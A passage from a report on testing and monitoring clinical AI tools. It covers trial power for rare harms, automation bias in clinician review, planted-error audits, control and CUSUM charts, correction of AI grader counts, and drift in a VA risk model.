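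The real model also allowed for differences between clinicians, so one officer with many unusually sick patients would have had less influence on the adjusted result. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the LLM group did better at 14 of the 16 clinics. This fits the explanation, but their method pulled the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average, so the 14 results are not independent evidence. The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is still compatible with no effect.

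### Why the trial cannot rule out rare harm

The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but serious harm is much rarer. Even if the tool caused no serious events among the 4,693 patients in the LLM group, the true rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,560, by the same rule of three used for laboratory tests. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so that rate would mean over 200 such events a year. This is an upper limit, not an estimate, and it assumes that reviewers would recognise every event the tool caused. The trial also excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom bad advice may be especially dangerous.

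Comparing hospital admissions and deaths between the groups avoids having to judge the cause of each event, but it takes far more patients. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level,

patients per group ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

About 4 in 1,000 patients in the trial's control group had a serious event. If the tool raised that rate, the total number of patients needed to detect the increase would be roughly:

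| Rate with the tool | Patients needed | Allowing for patients who share a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| 8 per 1,000 | 12,000 | 18,000 |
| 6 per 1,000 | 39,000 | 59,000 |
| 5 per 1,000 | 141,000 | 211,000 |

The last column multiplies the sample by 1.5, as the trial did, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues cite unpublished simulations with a similar finding, that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial and warn against treating its result as proof of equal safety.

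Only full use is likely to involve enough patients to reveal rare harm, but by then staff may have stopped reporting problems. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a European hospital that tried an LLM assistant with 28 doctors for a month before offering it to everyone. The assistant gained 1,028 users, but the volume of feedback fell.

### Trials of AI-written documents

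Other trials have tested generative AI that drafts documents instead of advising on treatment. Agweyu and colleagues cite a pilot trial in Japan in which clinicians produced better notes with an LLM than alone, with no loss of accuracy or efficiency. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, reports that AI-drafted discharge summaries were better than doctors' own and reduced safety risks. Better documents are only indirect evidence of better health. In Kenya, the notes clearly improved with the LLM, but the trial did not show fewer treatment failures.

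A trial of an AI note-writer could be quick if it measured only the time doctors spend on notes, which a record system can log automatically. By contrast, the Kenyan researchers had to telephone thousands of patients to learn whether they had recovered. But time savings are weak evidence of safety, because doctors can also save time by checking drafts less carefully.

### Trials or faster roll-out

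Randomised trials can be too slow for products that change every year. The Kenyan trial of GPT-4o enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published in June 2026, by which time newer models had surpassed GPT-4o. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that conventional trials are designed for a model that does not change. When a full trial is impractical, it recommends a silent stage followed by a limited roll-out with stopping rules set in advance. Britain's proposed staged authorisation follows similar reasoning.

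A roll-out without a comparison group can easily mislead. If a clinic introduces a tool in February and treatment failures fall by April, the end of the flu season may be the reason. Few products have had a proper comparison. HealthDay (2026) reports that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues examined 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA and found that only three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

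Randomising the order of the roll-out would avoid much of this problem at little extra cost. Few organisations can train everyone at once, so a network of 16 clinics could draw lots to decide which four start each month. The clinics still waiting to start would provide a comparison group in the same season. The network could stop after the first four if the error rate passed its limit. This design suits note-writers because audits can measure errors and system logs can measure time.

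A tool that recommends treatment, or acts without a clinician's approval, should have a full trial that measures patients' health before it is widely used. The model may be out of date by the time the results appear, but some of the findings will still be useful. For example, clinicians who respond poorly to red alerts are unlikely to respond better just because a newer model writes the advice.

Neither approach will detect rare harm in a single small organisation, but several organisations could randomise their roll-outs in the same way and pool the results. Patient numbers need not be an obstacle, since Penda alone has 100,000 visits in about three months. Following up those patients is the expensive part, but health systems that can link clinic visits to hospital and death records could do it for far less than 100,000 telephone interviews would cost.

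## Making clinician review work as a safeguard

Most AI-enabled clinical services rely on a clinician to catch the AI's errors. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). But clinicians in the Kenyan audit followed more than half of the harmful advice they received. Any hazard log based on clinicians catching 80% of errors needs evidence for that figure.

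### What a reviewer needs

In a 2026 commentary, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set out four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI. According to Duke Health's *Comment*, reviewers must understand the system, have enough time to check what it produces, be allowed to disagree with it, and be able to step in and stop it in practice. The reviewer must also notice the output in the first place. A hypothetical adviser that recommends doses of a blood thinner could fail on any of these:

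| What the reviewer needs | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|
| To notice the output | The dose is already on the order form and looks like the hospital's default |
| Knowledge and information | The screen does not show that the adviser used last week's kidney result |
| Time | Each check takes three minutes, and there are 40 in a shift |
| Authority | A junior doctor needs a consultant's permission to choose another dose |
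| A way to intervene | The order reaches the pharmacy before the doctor can cancel it |

Hospitals can easily make someone responsible for a check that the person cannot do. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examines the discharge of newborns, where nurses, the family and several specialists each have part of the relevant information. If an AI tool drafts the discharge summary, the professional who signs it may have no way to verify much of it. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argues that individual review also misses harms concentrated in particular groups of patients.

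The EU's AI Act addresses part of the problem. *Beyond Automation* explains that the Act requires hospitals to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people who have authority and support as well as training. The legal scholar Nicholson Price thinks current oversight still relies too heavily on individual clinicians, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

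Eren Akgün and Akgün (2026), in *Governing Generative AI in Healthcare*, use the term "epistemic placebo" for oversight that exists only on paper. They suggest auditors look for three signs of it: no named and qualified reviewer, no record of what reviewers accepted, rejected or changed, and no enforceable authority to overrule the AI. This test is quick and useful, but a service could pass it even if its reviewers miss most errors.

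### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers had demonstrated automation bias in clinicians well before LLMs became common in clinics. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients over 80, cut their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians were also shown which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that these explanations did not significantly reduce the loss of accuracy.

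Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

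Training in AI does not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, but the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes in the suggestions shown to one group. That group scored significantly lower than the group shown suggestions without errors, at 73% against 85% in the trial's preprint.

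A more recent study shows how a useful feature can make wrong advice more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an LLM's answer with passages from medical sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, the physician had been right and the LLM was wrong:

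| Physician's view of the cited passages | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|
| None supported the LLM's answer | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| At least one supported it | 8 of 23 (35%) |

A cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign citations at random, so the wrong answers with convincing citations may have been harder to recognise as wrong regardless of the citations. Even so, a hospital should not assume that source links make it safe to check an LLM's answers quickly.

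Other results are more encouraging. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people in which an AI tool explained its diagnoses of skin conditions. Wrong advice with an explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, but physicians' accuracy held steady. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats and found that step-by-step reasoning made physicians about 7% more accurate than an answer with no explanation. An explanation probably helps most when the reader knows enough to check it against the patient or the image.

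### When the clinician makes the result worse

Clinicians also reject good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model outperformed 78% of them, yet giving them its results did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its output too little weight. In a 2024 trial of 50 physicians, those with an LLM scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that the LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the group without it.

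Better design can narrow this gap. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its diagnosis with the clinician's and commented on the differences. The 70 clinicians scored 82% to 85% with it, against 75% with conventional resources. The AI alone scored highest, at 87% in the paper's results and 90% in its abstract, but that lead could be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and notes that clinicians with an LLM do better on average than those without one on several diagnostic measures, though the effects vary and publication bias is a serious concern.

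Whether review helps depends on two rates, and hospitals usually think about only one of them. Review reduces the number of errors if

AI error rate × share of errors corrected > (1 − AI error rate) × share of correct answers wrongly changed.

Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct answers:

| AI errors per 1,000 answers | Corrected | New errors from reviewers | Errors left |
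|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 27 | 67 |
| 50 | 30 | About 29 | About 49 |
| 20 | 12 | About 29 | About 37 |

When the same reviewers check the most accurate AI's output, they nearly double the number of errors. But this counts all errors equally, and catching one fatal overdose could outweigh making many harmless changes.

These experiments only weakly support removing the clinician, because written cases give the AI and the physician the same complete set of facts. A doctor on a ward may also see that the patient looks grey or know that the drug list belongs to someone else. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on information the AI cannot access and on actions that could cause serious harm. Hospitals should audit overrides as well as acceptances, since an override can also be a mistake. They can review low-stakes work less closely. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* suggests that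 administrative tasks may need only an audit afterwards, while treatment decisions need stronger checks beforehand.

### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is the tendency to pay less attention to alerts as they multiply. In a 2017 study of ordinary electronic reminders, Ancker and colleagues found that primary-care clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received in a visit. The most relevant recent study, by Huang and colleagues in 2026, concerns colonoscopy software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite it as showing that responses to these prompts declined over a sequence of procedures.

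Staff may respond to fewer alerts because they have learned that most are false, so a falling response rate does not prove that they are missing anything. The hospital needs to know how many of the ignored alerts were correct. Having someone else filter the alerts can help, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin point out that this may only move the work to other staff.

### Editing AI drafts

Checking drafts properly takes time that the tool is supposed to save. A GP who sees 30 patients a day and takes two minutes to check each draft spends an hour a day checking.

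In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care physicians to answer patients' messages with the help of AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited. The sample was small, and no real patient was waiting for a reply. Physicians may be more careful in practice, but they may also be more rushed.

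Evidence from real consultations gives some reassurance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, an LLM interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with this help from notes written without it, which suggests that the specialists were not copying the LLM's assessments wholesale. But this test could easily miss an occasional wrong detail, and the specialists were not editing ready-made notes.

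*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* lists edits, overrides and acceptances among the data a hospital can collect about its reviewers. These are easy to log but hard to interpret, because a GP who changes nothing may have read a perfect draft carefully or not read it at all.

### Loss of skill

A clinician who relies on AI every day may get worse at the work needed to check it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

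This is a worrying drop for such experienced doctors, but the study was not randomised. The patients and the endoscopists' workload may have differed between the two periods, and follow-up lasted only about three months. The study doesn't show whether the skill would return with practice. Sebin and Karaman Sebin say loss of skill is still poorly quantified.

Hospitals could have clinicians do some cases without AI and compare their results over time. This would also prepare them for outages. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists the ability to work safely when the system is unavailable as one of its conditions for meaningful oversight.

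### Showing the AI's view after the clinician's

In the skin-condition study, even physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its assessment before forming their own. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores between clinicians who saw the AI's assessment first and those who formed their own first, but the AI-first group did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

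The two findings are compatible because Everett and colleagues' AI was usually right, so deferring to it helped on average. Whether the clinician or the AI answers first matters most when the AI is wrong, so a hospital that relies on clinicians to catch the AI's errors should ask for their view first. This is only a partial safeguard, since the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study also answered first and still often gave up correct answers.

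The clinician's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues told their model to analyse each case independently before considering the clinician's view, but transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested the same risk by giving an LLM good and poor suggestions from clinicians. The simplest fix is to run the AI before the clinician types an assessment and hide the result until the clinician has committed to an answer.

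### Withholding or flagging doubtful advice

In the radiology research, AI advice helped most when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made performance worse. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, proposes showing AI help only when clinicians are unsure. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a related design for prostate scans, in which uncertain cases go to a radiologist. Both designs depend on the AI's confidence being low when it may be wrong, so a confident mistake will get through. Staff may also assume that all is well when the AI flags nothing.

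Another option is to show the advice with a warning. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI and six cases. ChatGPT's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average rating from three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these cues (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues, and the rating will fail whenever all the LLMs make the same mistake.

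### Planting known errors

A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rate directly by planting errors in some drafts and counting how many they correct. Airport security similarly uses software to add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In a clinic, the software must stop a planted error from reaching the record or the patient, and staff should know the programme exists. If managers use the results to punish individuals, staff will probably put their effort into spotting the tests.

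Small tests are imprecise. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 58% to 92%. If they catch 80 of 100, it narrows to about 71% to 87%. The hospital should plant omissions as well as wrong facts and report the catch rate for each separately, because omissions are harder to see. It should also include correct drafts to measure how often reviewers introduce errors.

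Planting too many errors will make the catch rate look better than it is. In a laboratory experiment from 2005, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The trials with errors in half the cases may therefore underestimate the share of errors that reviewers miss in practice.

### A second review for high-risk actions

If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, two should catch 96% if they are fully independent, but they rarely are. Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 errors, and 10 of those are omissions that nobody could spot from the draft. A second reviewer who reads the same draft and catches 80% of the other 10 will find only 8 more, for a total of 88%.

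The second reviewer should have different information from the first and preferably should not see the first reviewer's decision. For a drug order, a pharmacist could work out the dose from the patient's weight and kidney results before looking at the AI's recommendation. If each check takes five minutes, this is impractical for every repeat prescription but reasonable for chemotherapy.

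## Monitoring the service in daily use

A GP who corrects a mistake in one AI-drafted note cannot tell whether it happened once or now happens every day across the practice. Someone has to continually count errors across many patients, because the software, the patients and staff habits all change after launch.

### What to measure, from inputs to outcomes

Sebin and Karaman Sebin suggest indicators, responsible people and review schedules for each stage of their path from flaw to harm. The table below adapts these to a hypothetical AI tool that recommends blood thinner doses.

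| Layer | What to measure | How soon a problem shows | Who reviews it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing or unusual values, mix of patients | Hours or days | Data staff | Daily, by software |
| Outputs | Share of each dose recommended, errors in a sample, failed or slow responses | Days for a large shift, months for a small one | Technical owner and a clinician | Weekly |
| Staff response | Overrides, checking time, planted errors caught | Weeks | Clinical lead | Monthly |
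| Clinical actions | Doses given, extra blood tests, waiting times | Weeks | Pharmacist and service manager | Monthly |
| Patient outcomes | Bleeds, clots, deaths and near misses per 1,000 patients | Often months | Safety team | Serious events at once, totals quarterly |

Suppose the hospital's laboratory changes the units for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, so that a normal result is 88 instead of 1. The average input jumps on the first day. The adviser now recommends much lower doses for patients with healthy kidneys, as if their kidneys had failed, and a weekly count of recommendations would show the change. Pharmacists may override some of these recommendations. Clots from too little drug could take months to appear, and by then many patients may have had the wrong dose.

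The early layers give faster warning but weaker evidence of harm. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines an algorithm used across the Veterans Health Administration (VA). Nineteen of its inputs shifted noticeably over four years, but versions retrained without those inputs drifted just as much. A change in inputs is therefore a reason to check the outputs, but is seldom enough on its own to justify stopping a service.

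Hospitals already collect some useful signals for other purposes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists IT tickets and unusual processing times alongside overrides and near misses. It suggests that senior clinicians and safety teams review these signals weekly or monthly, and again after any incident, sudden change in performance or software update. Hospitals also need to save the AI's outputs. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a system at Stanford that stores each prediction with its inputs and a timestamp, so that staff can later compare the prediction with the patient's outcome.

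Every layer needs separate figures for different groups of patients, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) recommends. Suppose 10% of patients speak through an interpreter, and the share of their notes with serious errors rises from 1% to 5%. The share for all patients rises only to 1.4%. A random sample of 100 notes would include about 10 of theirs, too few to reveal the change, so reviewers should read extra notes from such groups and report the results separately.

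### Setting limits before launch

A control chart helps staff distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. It plots a measurement over time, with a line at the average and a limit that the measurement is unlikely to cross by chance. The limit is commonly three standard deviations from the average, where the standard deviation measures how much the figure normally varies. If reviewers read 100 notes a month and 1% usually contain a serious error, the average is one error a month and the standard deviation is also about one, so the upper limit is about four.

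If the true error rate stays the same, four or more errors will occur in about 1.8% of months, causing one false alarm every four and a half years on average. That is tolerable for one chart, but a hospital running 20 independent charts for different tools and patient groups has a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in any month. Hospitals should keep the number of charts small enough for staff to investigate every alarm.

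A control chart can show that a service is stable, but not that it is safe. A tool that has always made serious errors in 5% of notes will stay within limits calculated from its own past error rate. The hospital therefore also needs a limit based on the most harm the medical director has accepted, as recorded in the hazard log. It should act when the tool crosses either this limit or those on the control chart.

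Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, recommend that the team deploying a tool set its safety measures and thresholds before launch and plan how to work without it. For low-risk tools, they accept user feedback and occasional reviews as sufficient monitoring. The baseline for a monitoring chart can come from a silent trial or a period of supervised use, but it may be imprecise. For example, six serious errors in 600 notes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.2%. Recalculating the baseline after a few months will make it more precise, but recalculating it every month could make a slow decline look normal.

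*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes much existing monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. It recommends formal statistical tests, one for changes in the data and another for worse performance. Separate tests are sensible because either can happen without the other.

### How long a doubling of errors can go unnoticed

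Suppose the true rate of serious errors rises from 1% to 2%. A hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If *p*₀ is the usual rate and *p*₁ the higher one,

notes needed = {[1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)}².

This gives about 790 notes. Larger rises need far fewer:

| Serious errors rise from 1% to | Notes needed | Time at 100 notes a month |
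|---|---|---|
| 2% | 790 | 8 months |
| 3% | 240 | 2 to 3 months |
| 5% | 75 | Under a month |

In eight months, a group of practices that produces 40,000 notes a year would file about 270 serious errors above its usual number. Reviewers could read all 790 notes in one month, but this would take about 40 hours at three minutes a note.

The monthly control chart is no quicker on average. If the error rate doubles, each month has a 14% chance of reaching the four errors that trigger an alarm, so the alarm takes about seven months on average. There is roughly a one-in-six chance that a full year passes without an alarm.

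A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart can help because it adds up small excesses from month to month. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such charts in clinical AI. Statisticians have developed versions for surgery that allow for how ill each patient was. In a simple version for the note-writer, staff count each month's errors, subtract 1.5 (halfway between the usual one error a month and double that), and add the result to a running total that never goes below zero. They investigate when the total reaches 3.

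| Month | Serious errors in 100 notes | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3 | 3.5, investigate |

No single month reached four, so the ordinary chart would have given no alarm. With these settings, the two charts produce false alarms equally often, but the CUSUM chart detects a doubling in a little under six months on average, compared with seven for the ordinary chart. The gain is modest but requires no extra reviewing.

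### Correcting an AI grader's count

An AI grader can read every note, which makes it attractive for monitoring, but its flags are not a count of errors. Suppose a grader flags 5% of notes. Earlier comparison with clinicians showed that it flags 80% of notes with a serious error (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of sound notes (its specificity). The flagged notes then include both real errors and false alarms:

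share flagged = sensitivity × error rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − error rate).

Rearranging gives

error rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1),

or about 2.6%. Of 1,000 notes, about 26 have a serious error, and the grader flags 21 of them. It also flags 29 of the 974 sound notes, so 58% of its flags are false.

The corrected error rate depends heavily on the grader's specificity. It would be 1.3% if the true specificity were 96% and 3.8% if it were 98%. Even a check on 1,000 sound notes leaves the specificity uncertain by about one percentage point either way. A hospital should therefore be wary of any supplier that reports an exact error rate from an AI grader.

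Graders are much better at detecting a change, because they read so many notes. If the real error rate doubled from 2.6% to 5.2%, the share of notes they flag would rise from 5% to 7%. In a service that produces 3,300 notes a month, chance alone would rarely push that share above about 6%, so staff would probably see the rise in the first month.

This works only if the grader has stayed the same. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit in which changing only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They recommend regularly rescoring a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already labelled. Because those notes stay the same, a rise in the number flagged means the grader has changed. A fixed set cannot show how well the grader handles new kinds of patient, so clinicians should also review fresh notes without seeing its verdicts.

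The fresh notes must include some that the grader passed. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a note-writer that increasingly leaves out follow-up instructions while the grader's scores hold steady. In that case, only clinicians would notice the omissions. They suggest a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians and the grader disagree, although a rise could come from a change in the grader, the note-writer or the mix of patients. Reviewers will find serious errors slowly. In the example above, about 5 of the 950 unflagged notes contain one, so reviewers who read 100 of them a month would find a serious error roughly every two months.

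### Outcomes that arrive late or never

A hospital cannot check a 90-day prediction until 90 days have passed, and it may not discover a missed cancer for years. Meanwhile, it can track events that often precede harm, such as unplanned return visits within a week, though these are less reliable than the outcome itself.

Some outcomes never reach the hospital's records. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes monthly checks on two models in live use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, one of which predicts readmission. The researchers divided observed readmissions by predicted readmissions, and noted that they might miss patients readmitted elsewhere. Suppose the model correctly predicts 100 readmissions, but 20 of them are at other hospitals. The hospital would calculate a ratio of 0.8 and could wrongly conclude that the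 model overestimates risk. If staff then lowered every prediction by a fifth, the model would underestimate readmissions.

An alert that leads to effective treatment can also make the model's predictions look less accurate than they are. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, and 40 of them would deteriorate without early treatment. Staff treat them promptly and prevent half of those cases, so only 20 deteriorate. The share of correct alerts then appears to be 20% instead of 40%, and more effective treatment would lower it further. Retraining the model on these records could lead it to rate similar patients as low risk and stop alerting staff to them.

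Alerts can also distort results in the opposite direction, as in the sepsis study, where an alert could prompt the antibiotic orders that helped define a case. Hospitals can partly correct for distortion in either direction by comparing results with those from the silent trial, when nobody acted on the output. They can also compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are about equally ill but do not trigger an alert. Withholding some alerts at random would give a clearer answer, but it is ethical only where there is real doubt that the alerts help. At the least, hospitals should record what staff did after each alert.

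### Drift in the VA risk model

The VA algorithm that Kolla and colleagues studied shows how misleading an overall figure can be. It estimates the chance that a patient will die or be admitted to hospital within 90 days, and the VA uses it to plan care for more than five million people. The researchers recalculated scores for each December from 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what had happened to patients by the following March. They counted the top tenth of scores as high risk.

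| | December 2016 scores | December 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died or went into hospital | 3.8% | 3.0% |
| Share of those patients flagged (sensitivity) | 48% | 48% |
| Share of flagged patients who died or went into hospital (positive predictive value) | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.9% | 89.9% |

The fall in predictive value meant about 18,000 more false positives in the final year. Accuracy did not change and the AUC was stable, so anyone monitoring only those two figures would have missed the increase.

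The algorithm probably became only slightly worse at ranking patients. If its sensitivity had stayed the same while the outcome became rarer, the predictive value would still have fallen to about 14.4%. The VA could have reduced the false positives by flagging fewer patients, but it would then have missed more cases. Kolla and colleagues also found that the predicted risks had become less accurate for the highest-risk patients, for whom decisions matter most.

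The researchers link the drift mainly to the COVID-19 pandemic, but that may not fully explain it. Well over half of the fall in predictive value came between the December 2018 and December 2019 scores, and outcomes for the December 2019 group were tracked only until March 2020, when the pandemic was just beginning to disrupt American hospitals. Changes in how the VA provided or recorded care could also have contributed.

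The drift affected how the VA judged its own services. One quality measure, the share of high-risk patients who see a palliative care team, barely changed between the 2018 and 2020 scores, from 2.9% to 2.8%. But among the high-risk patients who had such a visit, the share who neither died nor went into hospital within the 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. Managers would have seen a steady measure that increasingly covered the wrong patients. Kolla and colleagues did this analysis afterwards. To find the problem at the time, the VA would have needed regular reports of predictive value.

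### Monitoring an agent that changes the record

The fullest published account of monitoring an AI agent in a health record comes from the makers of Hyperscribe, the tool that turns consultations into chart updates. Shah and colleagues combine four sources of information:

- *Scoring guides.* Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 guides for 823 cases, mostly real consultations. The company scores each new version of the software on these cases before release.
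- *Clinician feedback.* Users can comment during or after a consultation.
- *Technical measures.* The system logs delays and failures at each step from audio to chart.
- *Cost.* The team tracks spending on AI models and clinicians' time.

Across seven versions, the median score rose from 84% to about 95%. Most of the gain came in one step, when the team switched to newer underlying models. Three earlier rounds of changes to prompts and software had made almost no difference. The lower quartile rose more, from 50–58% to about 80%. This would matter more for safety than the rise in the median if low scores reflected dangerous errors, but the scores do not distinguish dangerous errors from poor style.

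The evidence from live use is thinner. Users sent 107 comments in about three months of 2025. Over that period, the share reporting errors fell from 79% to 30%, and the share with praise rose from 14% to 45%. The paper doesn't give the number of consultations, so these shares don't show how often errors occurred. Users may also have stopped reporting familiar problems. The comments still revealed faults that the scoring guides could not. For example, one clinician found that a paused recording had to be resumed before it could be stopped, and the company redesigned the controls.

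Percentages of comments can also hide how serious a problem is. The paper's list of investigation outcomes includes data from one patient contaminating another's record, with the cause still unclear. One confirmed case of this would deserve more attention than a dozen complaints about wordy notes.

The median delay was 8.1 seconds for each stretch of audio. In the experiments, 6.6% of attempts to produce a note hit an error, but automatic retries brought the completion rate to 99.6%. The completion rate does not measure whether the notes were right. The paper reports no patient outcomes.

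### Safety reports at Duke

Duke Health in North Carolina monitors AI through the safety-reporting system its staff already use. According to Joyce and colleagues, the system includes a flag for events that may involve AI. When a report has this flag, a clinician with AI expertise and a member of the AI governance team join the usual review. Each tool has a named clinical owner and model owner. Staff record other concerns, such as confusing screens or unfair results, in a separate central list.

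Dashboards then show the number of events by tool, location and severity, adjusted for differences in scale, which isn't possible with MAUDE because it lacks a denominator. Duke's approach should also take staff little extra effort. But the paper doesn't report how many events the flag has found or whether any tool became safer, and the flag depends on someone recognising that AI was involved. A list of the AI tools on each ward could let the safety team add some flags itself.

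Bryan Health, also described by Joyce and colleagues, is at an earlier stage. It has five specialist groups, each with 12 questions to assess proposed AI tools before launch, but it is still working out criteria for monitoring them afterwards.

### How many hospitals monitor, and what it costs

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 79% of US hospitals using predictive AI said they had done some evaluation or monitoring after launch, and 58% said they had done so for all or most of their models. A further 18% did not know. The survey was meant for the person who knew most about the hospital's IT, so in those hospitals the results of any monitoring were probably not reaching the people who run the software.

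The headline figure may overstate how well hospitals monitor AI, because hospitals described their own practice and a single check after launch could count as much as a monthly audit. The question also covered only predictive AI, whereas by 2025 more hospitals used generative AI. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to report checking their models locally for accuracy and bias, according to Chang and colleagues. Manufacturers seem to do no better. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA included a plan for surveillance after launch.

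Good figures on cost are scarce. Shah and colleagues report $25,334 for computing and 919 hours of clinicians' time. Their cost per scoring guide implies a rate of roughly $100 an hour, which puts the clinicians' time at about $92,000, nearly four-fifths of the total. Much of this was the one-off cost of building the test, and each later version cost about $3,600 in computing. The figures cover the manufacturer's testing more than the monitoring a hospital would do.

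A hospital's own costs depend mainly on how many outputs people read. Reviewing 100 notes a month at three minutes each takes 60 hours a year, or about $6,000 at the same rate. That is cheap for one tool, but Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using AI had an average of 9.4 uses for it. Reviewing each one as much would take more than 560 hours a year, excluding the time needed to investigate alarms.

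The evidence on budgets is weak but suggests a shortage. Pennic (2025), in *AI Risk Alert*, reports a market-research survey of 182 US hospital leaders, who planned to spend a median of 4.2% of their combined IT and quality budgets on AI governance and safety in 2026. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports a survey of just over two dozen health-system leaders. Of these, 92% tested outside suppliers' AI before use, but they did not agree on how to measure success. They named limited resources, time and specialist staff as the main barriers to adopting AI.

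### Local, shared or supplier-run monitoring

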